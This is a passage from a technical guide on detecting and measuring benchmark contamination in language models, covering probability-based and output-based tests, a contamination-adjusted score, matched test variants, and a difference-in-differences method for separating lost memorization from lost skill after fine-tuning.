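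A semantic duplicate seems to act more like practice for a particular exam than like a memorized answer, so tests that ask a model to recite the item won't detect the duplicate.

### Using token probabilities

A model should have a low loss on text it has memorized, so the usual test compares the model's average loss on the benchmark with its loss on similar text it can't have seen. But a question in plain, predictable language has a low loss whether or not the model has seen it.

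Min-K% tries to correct for this by looking only at the tokens that were hardest to predict. Its score is

$$F = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $M$ is the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, set K to 10. For a question of 50 tokens, that means the five least likely ones. If each had a probability of 1%, the score is −4.6, and if each had a probability of 60%, it is −0.5. An unseen question will usually contain a few improbable words, so a score near zero suggests memorization.

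Neither measure has a natural cutoff, so researchers rate them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen item from the training data scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen item from outside it. Random guessing gets 50% and a perfect measure gets 100%.

In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such measures detect deliberate overfitting. They fine-tuned each of three models on 200 mathematics problems, for 10 or 20 passes, and then tried to tell those problems from 200 others. AUROC stayed between 51% and 65% for loss, Min-K% and a third measure that adjusts the loss for how compressible the text is. For Qwen3-4B, the AUROC for loss rose from 56% before this training to 60% after 20 passes. For DeepSeek-Math, it was 65% before the training and stayed there.

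The DeepSeek-Math result shows that the test can give false positives. With 200 problems in each group, chance alone would rarely move the AUROC more than about 6 points from 50%, so the two groups must have differed in some other way, probably because they came partly from different collections of problems. An AUROC of 65% on a real benchmark could have a similar cause.

The audit is less conclusive about how much memorization these measures miss. Twenty passes over 200 problems in batches of 32 is only about 125 updates, so the models may not have memorized many of the problems. The audit also tested detection of recent fine-tuning examples, not pretraining data. Li and colleagues note that Min-K% reached 88% at detecting copyrighted books in earlier work.

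The order of a benchmark's questions allows a better-controlled test, which Oren, Meister and colleagues proposed in 2023. Questions in a published test file usually come in an arbitrary order. A model that never trained on the file should give that order no higher probability than any other. The researcher joins the questions in the published order, computes the log-probability of the whole text, and repeats this for $m$ random shuffles. If $c$ of the shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, then

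$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + m}$$

If the base model assigns the published question order a higher probability than any of 99 random shuffles, $p$ is 0.01. Every version contains the same questions, so predictable wording can't cause a false positive. But the calculation is invalid for a test sorted by topic or difficulty, and it misses contamination if the questions entered the training data separately or in another order. A positive result also doesn't identify which items the model memorized.

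### Using only the model's output

In the completion test, the model gets the first part of a question and has to produce the rest word for word. Researchers used this test to show that Qwen2.5 models had memorized much of MATH-500. A model may also be able to guess some of the rest without having memorized it. Running the same test on problems written after the model's training shows how often that happens.

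For multiple-choice tests, a researcher can hide an option instead. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong option, told the model which answer was correct, and asked for the exact text of the hidden one. The six models they tested reproduced it 14.2% of the time on average. An exact match is fairly good evidence of memorization, because a wrong answer can usually take many forms. The evidence is weaker when the options follow a pattern. For example, a model given "Wrong, Wrong", "Wrong, Not wrong" and "Not wrong, Wrong" can infer the fourth option.

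Their headline figure is much higher because it uses a looser rule, which also accepted half of the option's words or the exact restoration of a missing word in the question. Under this rule, 72.5% of questions counted as contaminated, and they conclude that the models had memorized the vast majority of MMLU. That doesn't follow, because anyone fluent in English can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. They compared the models' results with random draws from the vocabulary, but should have compared them with the same models' results on new questions.

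DeepSeek-R1's results also look like a measurement error. It restored no options or words exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a diffuse form of memorization. But R1 is a strong reasoning model, and in another of their experiments it answered only 29.2% of four-option questions correctly, barely better than guessing. It seems more likely that their program misread R1's answers.

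### A continuation test of four base models

In the continuation test, a base model answers one test question and may then go on to write another. The prompt contains no part of this second question. If the second question is a real item from the same test, and the model also writes its answer, the model is unlikely to have produced both by guessing.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ran this test on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. For each question in each benchmark, they gave the model a few solved examples and the question, and switched off the settings that normally end an answer, so that it kept writing until it reached a length limit. A program then compared the output with the rest of the test, leaving out the question and examples in the prompt.

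An item counted as reproduced only if the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer appeared together. The program ignored capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so other working solutions didn't count.

The table gives the percentage of each test that the models reproduced, for eight of the benchmarks.

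| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| WinoGrande | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| MMLU | <0.1 | <0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 2.4 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

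ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, had memorized several tests. After answering one HumanEval problem, it wrote out the next four in order with their solutions, including the original's misspelling "examble". After one question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, 14 of the next 15 items it wrote matched the test's items completely. The order test is also meant to detect this kind of memory.

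The WinoGrande results are false positives. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can work out the other without having memorized it. All four models reproduced similar shares of WinoGrande, including the two that reproduced little else.

False negatives are harder to spot. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but tests solutions more thoroughly, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the matching solution for only 6.1%. The low figure in the table therefore reflects the matching rule rather than a lack of exposure to the problems.

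The percentages for different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because the models could write 2,048 tokens after each GSM8K question but only 256 after each MMLU question. MATH-500 is a selection from the much larger MATH test, so a model that had memorized the full test in order would mostly continue with problems outside the selection. A model that had memorized items one at a time might never produce one after being given another. Qin and colleagues caution that a zero doesn't prove that the training data were clean.

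Even a complete match doesn't always show that the model memorized the answer. For GSM8K, only the final number had to match, so a model could recall the question and then solve it. It could do the same with a multiple-choice question. But a model is much less likely to reproduce a program word for word by solving the problem.

### What the Anti-Hack score measures

To measure how much a score depends on reproduced items, Qin and colleagues define an Anti-Hack score, which counts all of them as wrong:

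$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(1 - r_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in the test, $s_i$ is the model's score on item $i$ in an ordinary evaluation, and $r_i$ is 1 if the model reproduced the item in the continuation test and 0 if it didn't. The adjustment lowered DeepSeek's average score over the 20 benchmarks from 77.95 to 76.48, Hy3's from 79.86 to 78.55, MiMo's from 80.01 to 75.03, and ERNIE's from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved ERNIE from first place to last. About a third of DeepSeek's loss came from the false positives on WinoGrande.

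The Anti-Hack score counts every memorized item as one that the model couldn't have solved. This lowered ERNIE's score on HumanEval from 100 to 3.66. On HumanEval+, which has the same problems, the score fell only from 84.76 to 78.66, because few of the reproduced solutions matched. The two adjusted scores can't both be accurate measures of ERNIE's programming skill.

The score is better understood as a lower bound on skill, since a model may be able to solve some of the items it has memorized. It is a lower bound only if the continuation test detected every item on which memorization inflated the score, because undetected items still earn credit.

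Readers can use the published figures to calculate how often ERNIE was right on the items it reproduced and on the rest of each test.

| Benchmark | Score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on reproduced items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 98.60 | 14.20 | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.21 | 17.21 | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.15 | 32.81 | 76% | 50% |

If the remaining items were equally hard and ERNIE hadn't memorized them, its accuracy on them would estimate its skill. Memorization would then have inflated its GSM8K score by about 5 points, whereas the Anti-Hack score subtracts 74. On GPQA-Main, a test of graduate-level science, the inflation would be about 9 points. Subtracting that leaves 50%, which is close to the other three models' scores of 48% to 51% and makes the estimate more believable.

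Both assumptions could be wrong, though. ERNIE may have memorized items that it didn't reproduce, in which case the estimates are too low. The items it did reproduce may also have been easier even without memorization, which would make the estimates too high.

The share of a test that a model has memorized is a poor guide to how far its score could fall if it later forgets those items. ERNIE reproduced far more of OpenBookQA than of GPQA-Main, but it could apparently have answered nearly all of the OpenBookQA questions without memorizing them. It could lose more points by forgetting items from GPQA-Main, even though it reproduced only a third of that test.

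### Do models do worse on questions they have memorized?

Xu and colleagues report that models were less accurate on test questions they had memorized. They gave three models with about 7 billion parameters the name of the MMLU benchmark, five examples and a question without its options. If a model then produced all the options exactly, they counted the question as memorized. Depending on the model, between 909 and 982 of the 14,006 questions were memorized, and accuracy on them was 47.2% lower on average than on the others. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn some material by rote without understanding it.

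A simpler explanation is that many of these questions weren't memorized. MMLU's moral scenarios questions all have the same four options, so a model that sees five examples can produce the options for the next question. Xu and colleagues say they removed questions with repeated options to avoid this problem. But they removed only 36 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions, and the moral scenarios alone number 895. Most of the questions they counted as memorized could be moral scenarios, on which small models often score little better than chance.

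A model can recite a question without knowing the answer. The test that Xu and colleagues used checks whether a model knows the options, but not whether it knows which one is right. Yang and colleagues found that questions without their answers gave no significant advantage, so a researcher should also check whether the model recalls the answers.

### Testing the fine-tuned model as well

Researchers should test the fine-tuned model, for the reason Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment showed, but they also need the base model's results. Testing only the fine-tuned model could miss answers that the base model had memorized and the fine-tuned model has lost, and losing those answers could explain a drop in the score.

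The fine-tuned model is also harder to test. Most fine-tuning teaches a model to stop after answering, so it may no longer continue into the next test item even if it could still recall that item. Other methods can sometimes reveal what the model memorized. Qin and colleagues had Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a fine-tuned model, list the instructions it had received for tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. In 34 of 66 tasks, an automatic judge found that the list included rules from the hidden grading tests that weren't in the instructions. For its predecessor, Kimi-K3, the count was 6.

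Reinforcement learning can also make memorized test items harder to detect from token probabilities. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a stronger model's worked solutions, including solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks. They then trained it with GRPO on clean data. The best detector before GRPO was LiRA, which compares the model's loss on an item with that of a reference model. Its average AUROC fell from 89.1% to 80.1% after GRPO, while the plain loss test's fell from 75.5% to 61.3%. With longer GRPO training, the loss test and Min-K% performed close to chance.

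The contaminated model's scores remained inflated. These are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Model | After SFT | After SFT and clean GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 47.23 | 45.55 | −1.68 |
| Clean | 38.41 | 40.53 | +2.12 |
| Difference | 8.82 | 5.02 | −3.80 |

Wang and colleagues report that 7.14 points of inflation remain after GRPO, but they compare the contaminated model after GRPO with the clean model before it. When both have had GRPO, the gap is 5.02 points. By this second comparison, GRPO removed over 40% of the inflation, although Wang and colleagues conclude that further training doesn't make a model forget contamination. The contaminated model's score fell while the clean model's rose, as in Yang and colleagues' translation task, but the changes here are small and two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both scores rose,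 but the clean model's rose more.

Some of the fall in AUROC may therefore reflect a real loss of recall. But Wang and colleagues also found a cause in GRPO's usual clipping rule, which limits how much unusual responses can influence an update. Without clipping, the AUROC of the loss test fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. Their explanation is that, with clipping, GRPO increases the probability of correct answers more for unseen questions than for memorized ones, whose answers were already likely. The two groups then look more alike, even if the model can still recall the memorized answers.

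Detection can fail without any reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models that could already reason at length on benchmark questions with worked solutions, and made this the final training step. The average score of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, rose from 48.38 to 60.14, yet most detectors did little better than guessing. The training had also made the models more confident on similar questions that they hadn't seen.

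In both experiments, the contamination happened during fine-tuning, so they don't show how well GRPO hides answers memorized in pretraining. But they do make a negative result on a fine-tuned model hard to trust. A researcher who has the base model should run the test on both checkpoints with the same prompts. If the fine-tuned model recites fewer items than the base model, it may have forgotten the others or only become less likely to write them out.

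### Choosing a test

The best choice for each level of access is usually the test that depends least on guessing what an unexposed model would do.

| Access | Test to run | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | N-gram search, then an embedding search for semantic duplicates | Finds exposure, which may not have led to memorization |
| Token probabilities | Order test for the benchmark as a whole; loss or Min-K% for single items, with similar unseen items for comparison | The order test misses shuffled copies; loss and Min-K% also respond to wording |
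| A base model's output | Continuation test, then question completion | Misses items memorized separately or in other words |
| Only a fine-tuned model's output | Question completion or a hidden option, with new questions for comparison | A negative result says little about the base model |

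## Choosing a comparison test the model cannot have memorized

If a base model had memorized part of a benchmark and its score fell after fine-tuning, a researcher can check whether the model lost skill by running both checkpoints on a second test. This should be a matched variant, which tests the same skill at similar difficulty with items the model is not expected to have memorized.

A test the model cannot have memorized is hard to match to the original benchmark. Small edits to the original questions keep the difficulty about the same, but the model may still be able to recall the answers. Entirely new questions prevent recall, but they may be harder or test something slightly different.

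Here is an invented multiple-choice problem with three common edits.

| Version | Problem | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A baker fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 140 rolls. How many rolls are left? | A: 30, B: 40, C: 50, D: 180 | B |
| Paraphrase | Each of a baker's 12 trays has 15 rolls on it. Customers buy 140 of the rolls. How many remain? | A: 30, B: 40, C: 50, D: 180 | B |
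| Changed numbers | A baker fills 14 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 130 rolls. How many rolls are left? | A: 80, B: 70, C: 90, D: 210 | A |
| Changed options | Same as the original | A: 30, B: None of the other answers, C: 50, D: 180 | B |

### Rewording the question

If a question is paraphrased, a model can't rely on having memorized its exact wording. But the answer is still 40, and the baker, the trays and the numbers may still be enough for the model to produce it from memory. A careful paraphrase barely changes the difficulty. Language models can write thousands of paraphrases cheaply, but somebody has to check that each one keeps the original meaning.

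Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of altering a benchmark, most of which reword it. They took ten models that had passed three contamination checks and fine-tuned them on the test questions of five benchmarks, which gave them a clean and a contaminated version of each model. They then calculated two numbers for each alteration:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c_i = c'_i] \qquad \text{resistance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c'_i = d'_i]$$

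Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $c_i$ is 1 if the clean model gets original question $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. $c'_i$ and $d'_i$ are the clean and contaminated models' results on the altered question. Fidelity is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result before and after the alteration. Resistance is the share of altered questions on which the clean and contaminated models get the same result, so it should be high if the alteration blocks recall.

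Rewording the test barely helped. On unaltered MMLU, resistance was 0.882 after mild contamination, meaning that training on the test changed the result on 11.8% of the questions. Replacing words with synonyms raised resistance only to 0.888, and translating the test into Chinese and back raised it only to 0.886. None of the 16 alterations meant to preserve a question's meaning was significantly more resistant than the unaltered test on all five benchmarks.

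Other experiments found that rewording does block recall. Schaeffer and colleagues' small models scored almost zero on reworded problems. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on text that included paraphrased MMLU questions, and the models couldn't answer the original versions.

The difference may come from when the models saw the test. Sun, Wang and colleagues trained finished models on it just before testing them, while the other two groups mixed it into pretraining. The pretraining experiments more closely resemble a contaminated base model, but they used small models, and larger ones may connect different wordings of the same question more easily. A researcher therefore can't assume that a paraphrase will stop a large model from recalling the answer.

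Reddy and Karmakar tested six well-known models for contamination by rewording benchmark questions. They took 100 MMLU questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o write two new versions of each, one a paraphrase and the other with names replaced by indirect references, so "Napoleon" might become "the emperor who lost at Waterloo". Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. They conclude that the models rely partly on familiar wording.

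The evidence for this is weak. Questions with indirect references are probably harder because the model has to work out who they are about. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on its own paraphrases than on the originals, which memorization can't explain. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on one model's score is nearly 10 points either way. The breakdown by subject also puts the drop for indirect references at 11.5 points instead of 7.0. The largest drops were in law and moral scenarios, where the answer can depend on small details that a paraphrase can easily change. There was no clean model to show how much harder the new versions were.

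### Changing the numbers

If the numbers in the problem are changed, a model that recalls the original answer, 40, will be wrong. It can still use a memorized method, which here is to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third. This matters less than recalling the answer, because a model that can apply the method to new numbers has at least part of the skill, although it may fail on problems that need a different method.

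These variants are easy to make when a program can calculate the new answers, but the numbers still need to be chosen carefully. Swapping 12 and 15 would leave the answer at 40, so a memorized answer would still count as correct. Changing 140 to 410 would have the baker sell more rolls than there are. Using 17 trays of 13 rolls would make the multiplication harder without changing the reasoning.

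Li and colleagues built a four-part test from 100 competition mathematics problems, adding three paraphrases, three versions with changed numbers and five translations of each. Each model made 48 attempts at each original problem and 16 at each new version, or 22,400 attempts per model. They expected a real gain in skill to show up on every version, and a gain from memorization to show up mainly on the original.

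Their main scores can't show whether this happened, because a problem counted as solved if a model solved any version of it. But they also report how consistently the models solved different paraphrases of the same problem. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved at least one of the three paraphrases for 53% of problems, but all three for only 26%. For the fully trained version, the figures were 89% and 84%.

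This looks as if the base model depended heavily on wording, but it could also happen by chance. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, whatever the wording. The chance that it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{16} \approx 0.56$$

The model would then solve all three paraphrases about 18% of the time and at least one about 91% of the time. To check for this, Li and colleagues split the 48 attempts at each original problem into three batches of 16. They found the same improvement in consistency with training, even though the wording was identical. Researchers measuring lost recall should therefore compare the average success rate on each version, not whether the model ever solved it.

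### Changing the answer options

Reordering the options stops a model from relying on a memorized letter, but it can still pick the right answer by its memorized text. Replacing the right option with "None of the other answers" removes that text. In the table, however, the correct letter is still B, so the options need shuffling as well. The edit takes little work, since a script can make it for any multiple-choice test that doesn't already have such an option.

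Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made this replacement in 13,346 MMLU questions and in 950 university-entrance-level questions from a Spanish exam that had never been public. These are averages over 16 models, calculated from their results.

| Test | Original accuracy | With "None of the other answers" | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, in English | 66% | 30% | 36 |
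| Private exam, in Spanish | 69% | 38% | 31 |

The models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the larger loss on MMLU, the public test, as a sign of contamination. But the models lost half their accuracy even on the private exam, which they can't have memorized because it was unpublished. Most of the drop on MMLU therefore probably has nothing to do with memorized questions. The gap between the two losses is a better guide to contamination than the MMLU loss alone, though the exams also differ in subject matter and difficulty.

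Many of the models seem to have avoided the new option. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 68% to 10% on the private exam, far below chance. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learned in pretraining that "None of the others" is rarely the right answer. The two models that lost the least on the private exam reason at length before answering, which makes it easier to rule out the options one at a time.

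The edit doesn't fully prevent recall either. A model that has memorized the answer 40 can choose "None of the other answers" without doing any arithmetic, because 40 is not among the options.

### Translating the test

Translating a test keeps the model from relying on memory of the original wording, but it can still recall numbers, option letters and facts in any language. Sun, Wang and colleagues found that translating MMLU into Chinese left resistance at 0.880, no better than the unaltered test. The same translation raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966 on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places. The difference may arise because the models had to write out their answers on RepliQA but only pick an option on MMLU.

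Professional translation costs more than machine translation, but the bigger problem is that translation can change how hard the test is for the model. A model may be much better at some languages than others, and fine-tuning can change the gap. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen3-4B solved in a single attempt in Li and colleagues' experiments.

| Language | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning |
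|---|---|---|
| English | 9.6 | 37.3 |
| Spanish | 15.0 | 38.4 |
| Swahili | 1.8 | 15.4 |

The gap between English and Swahili grew from 7.8 to 21.9 points. Someone using the Swahili version as the comparison test might think memorization caused part of the English gain, when the model may just read Swahili badly.

In Sánchez Salido and colleagues' averages, models lost slightly less in a test's original language than in translation. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish, and on the private exam it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English. Sánchez Salido and colleagues nevertheless write that models lost more in the original language, which would suggest contamination.

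### Generating new problems

A program can generate problems at test time, so the model cannot recall any particular item, although it may still remember the template behind it. Once someone has written the program, it can generate more problems with almost no extra work. GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, generates problems by putting new values into templates based on GSM8K.

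O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, went further and changed the rules of arithmetic. A plus sign might mean multiplication, for instance, and the model had to work this out from examples. They generated five sets of 405 problems, and models' scores varied little between sets. But the test measures a different skill from GSM8K. Without examples or an explanation of the rules, GPT-5 scored 19.8%, about the share of problems for which ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.7% and the version specialized in mathematics scored 20.4%. A researcher who used this test as a variant could conclude that specializing in mathematics had made the model worse at ordinary arithmetic.

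A language model can also write new questions based on old ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues tested four ways of doing this on MMLU. The best reached a resistance of 0.971, but its fidelity was only 0.655. One original question asked for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. Its replacement asked how this reaction compared with other reactions between acids and bases, which is much harder. The language model also wrote the answers, so some were wrong.

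### Writing replicas and finding unseen questions

In a freshly written replica, people write new questions to match the style and difficulty of the old test. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K in 2024, creating GSM1k, and O'Brien and colleagues note that performance dropped on the new test. A model can't answer a replica by recalling the original questions and answers, so the only advantage left from having seen the old test is general familiarity with that kind of problem. If the writers get the difficulty right, a replica is the closest thing to a true matched variant.

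The main disadvantage of a replica is its cost. Sun, Wang and colleagues report that the 448 questions of GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each. Grade-school arithmetic questions should be much cheaper because they don't need specialists. Another disadvantage is that later models may train on the replica once it is published.

Researchers can avoid most of the work of writing new questions by using other people's questions dated after the model's training cutoff. Li and colleagues used problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest. The model can't have memorized the published solution to a new problem, though the problem can still resemble an old one. The researcher has to check the cutoff for fine-tuning data as well as pretraining data, since developers often fine-tune on more recent material.

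Contests also produce few problems, and with 30 questions, the margin of error on a score can reach 18 points either way. A newer contest also isn't necessarily as hard as an older one. Li and colleagues also used 40 problems from the 2023 AMC, an easier contest, and warn that models may have seen them. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved 22.4% of the AMC problems in one attempt but only 2.5% of the AIME problems. Most of that gap could come from difficulty, so it is weak evidence of memorization.

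Private tests offer the strongest protection against all forms of item memorization, as long as they stay private. Their owners have to write and guard the questions, and outsiders can't check them for errors. Testing a model through a commercial service also sends the questions to a company that might train on them later. The Spanish exam was useful to Sánchez Salido and colleagues because they could make the same edit to a private test and a public one. But raw scores on the exam can't be used to measure how much memorization inflated MMLU scores, because the exam wasn't designed to match MMLU.

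### Changed coding tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs. It makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, such as requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the solutions and tests to match. An agent can no longer pass by repeating a memorized solution in full, but it may still have memorized much of the surrounding code. Changing these tasks also takes more work than changing an arithmetic problem, because someone has to get the solution and tests working again.

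In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two models.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks solved | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Changed tasks solved | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the original tasks, but the changed tasks may also be harder, because an additional requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. They don't report how a clean model did on the two versions, so the similar drops would fit either explanation. The 2.5-point difference between the drops is too small to mean much with 89 tasks and only two attempts at each changed one.

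The original tasks also had some protection against memorization. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch, and the solutions were never added to the public software projects that the tasks concern. A model could not have learned the solutions from the projects' code, but it could have trained on them after the benchmark came out.

### When memory makes a variant harder

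The gap between a model's scores on the original test and the variant includes the effects of any extra difficulty, ambiguous wording or unfamiliar format in the variant, as well as inflation from memorization. Memorization can also widen the gap by making the model do worse on a variant of an item than it would if it had never seen the original.

Wei and colleagues inserted items from WinoGrande, a test made of paired sentences with opposite answers, into the pretraining text. Some items appeared as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the models in the other format, accuracy was lower on items the models had seen than on items they hadn't. For items inserted as multiple-choice questions and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

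The models also did worse on the partners of sentences they had seen, perhaps because they remembered the first sentence's answer and repeated it. An agent could make the same mistake if it remembers the original version of a MaxxBench task and overlooks the changed requirement. It is less clear why accuracy was lower across formats.

Misleading memories of the original test items can lower a base model's score on a variant, which can distort a comparison before and after fine-tuning. Suppose a base model would score 70 on the variant from skill alone, but these memories reduce its score to 65. Fine-tuning then removes all the misleading memories and 4 points of skill. The score rises to 66, and a researcher might conclude that the model had improved when its skill had fallen.

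To check whether memory of the original test is interfering with answers on the variant, the researcher can divide the variant's items by whether the base model could reproduce the originals. If the model does worse on the items whose originals it could reproduce, and clean models don't, memory is probably interfering. New questions with no direct counterpart in the original test avoid most of this problem.

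### Matching the difficulty

A researcher can't tell whether two tests are equally hard by reading them, so matching them takes several checks.

1. Check every answer. A program can recalculate arithmetic, and a specialist should answer knowledge questions without seeing the key. One of the alterations that Sun, Wang and colleagues tested turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong. For code, somebody also has to check that the description is clear and that the tests accept any valid solution. *RealSWE* (2026) describes how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 coding tasks in this way and kept only 500.

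2. Compare human solution rates. People with similar backgrounds should get a random mixture of old and new questions, with the same time limit and no indication of which is which. This takes more answers than one might expect. If people solve about 70% of the questions, measuring the difference to within 3 points takes about 1,800 answers per version. A few dozen answers would catch only a gross mismatch.

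3. Run models known to be clean. These can be models whose training ended before the original test came out, or open models whose training data the researcher has searched. If they average 60% on the original and 55% on the variant, the variant is about 5 points harder for them. Clean models should be about as capable as the model under study, since a change that makes no difference to a strong model can defeat a weak one.

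4. Avoid tests that are far too easy or too hard. *RealSWE* had to leave out 19 candidate tasks from DeepSWE because the best of its models solved none of them even before any changes. A score that starts at zero can't fall, and a score near 100% may hide a small loss of skill.

People don't share models' trouble with unfamiliar answer formats, so human and model solution rates can differ. The clean models are therefore particularly important for variants with changed options.

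Sun, Wang and colleagues want a variant to match the original question by question, which is more than this diagnosis needs. Suppose a clean model gets 70% on two unrelated tests of equal difficulty. If we paired their questions at random, the results would agree on only 58% of the pairs, since $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. The tests would have low fidelity but still be fine for comparing average scores.

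A constant difference in difficulty is less of a problem for measuring a change than for measuring inflation, because it affects the variant both before and after fine-tuning. A more serious risk is that fine-tuning changes how well the model handles the variant's wording or format. The best check, when resources allow, is to give a clean model the same fine-tuning. Its scores on the original and the variant should change by about the same amount.

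### Mathematics, code and factual knowledge

For mathematics, changing the numbers in the original problems is a good first choice because a program can produce many variants and verify the answers. If the result matters, a newly written replica of the test is worth the effort, since it also prevents the model from reusing a method it remembers from a particular problem. Recent contest problems are a useful supplement, but there are too few of them to measure a small drop.

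For code, the best comparison test is a set of new tasks with unpublished tests. Modified versions of old tasks are a reasonable substitute if models that were not trained on the originals score about the same on both. Renaming variables or rewording the description is unlikely to be enough, because a model could still reproduce most of the memorized solution.

Factual knowledge is the hardest case because changing the numbers in a history question makes it false, and questions about events after the training cutoff test facts the model had no chance to learn. The best option is a set of new questions, preferably kept private, about equally well-known facts from the same period and subject. Paraphrases are easier to write, but a correct answer to one doesn't show whether the model knows the fact or just remembers the test item.

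## Splitting the drop into lost memorization and lost skill

A researcher with a matched variant of the test can score both the base model and the fine-tuned model on the original and the variant. Suppose the base model scores 80% on the original and 70% on the variant, and the fine-tuned model scores 72% and 68%. The 2-point drop on the variant is an estimate of lost skill, because the model had no memorized answers to the variant. The score on the original fell by 8 points, and the other 6 points of that drop are an estimate of lost memorization.

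The gap between the two tests shrank from 10 points to 4, which gives the same 6 points. Statisticians call this calculation a difference in differences.

### Why a difference in difficulty cancels out

The variant doesn't have to be exactly as hard as the original. As before, $K$ is skill, $M$ is inflation and $E$ is right answers that the grader marks wrong. With $t = 0$ before fine-tuning and $t = 1$ after, the scores on the original and the variant are

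$$O_t = K_t + M_t - E_t \qquad V_t = K_t - E_t - d_t + m_t$$

Here $d_t$ is the number of points the model loses on the variant because its questions are harder or have a less familiar wording or format, and $m_t$ is any help it gets on the variant from its memory of the original. Subtracting one drop from the other gives

$$D = (O_0 - O_1) - (V_0 - V_1) = (M_0 - M_1) - (m_0 - m_1) - (d_1 - d_0)$$

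Skill and grading errors affect both tests equally, so they cancel. The variant's extra difficulty also cancels, whether it is 2 points or 20, as long as fine-tuning doesn't change it. If that holds and memory of the original doesn't help on the variant, $D$ equals $M_0 - M_1$, the inflation that the model lost.

Real variants can be that much harder. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' accuracy on original questions and paraphrases. On HellaSwag, clean base models scored about 21 points higher on the originals, a gap that could easily be mistaken for memorization. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted a clean base model's gap from each fine-tuned model's gap. According to *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026), a study of benchmark audits that use rewritten questions, the gap was 18.7 points wider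 than the base model's for models trained on the test itself, but just 1.2 points narrower for models trained only on practice questions.

Opoku and Banahene saw the same thing when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. On GSM8K questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data, accuracy fell by nine points on both the original wording and the rewritten versions. The equal drops gave no sign of lost memorization, though someone who had only the original scores might have suspected it.

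### How the assumptions can fail

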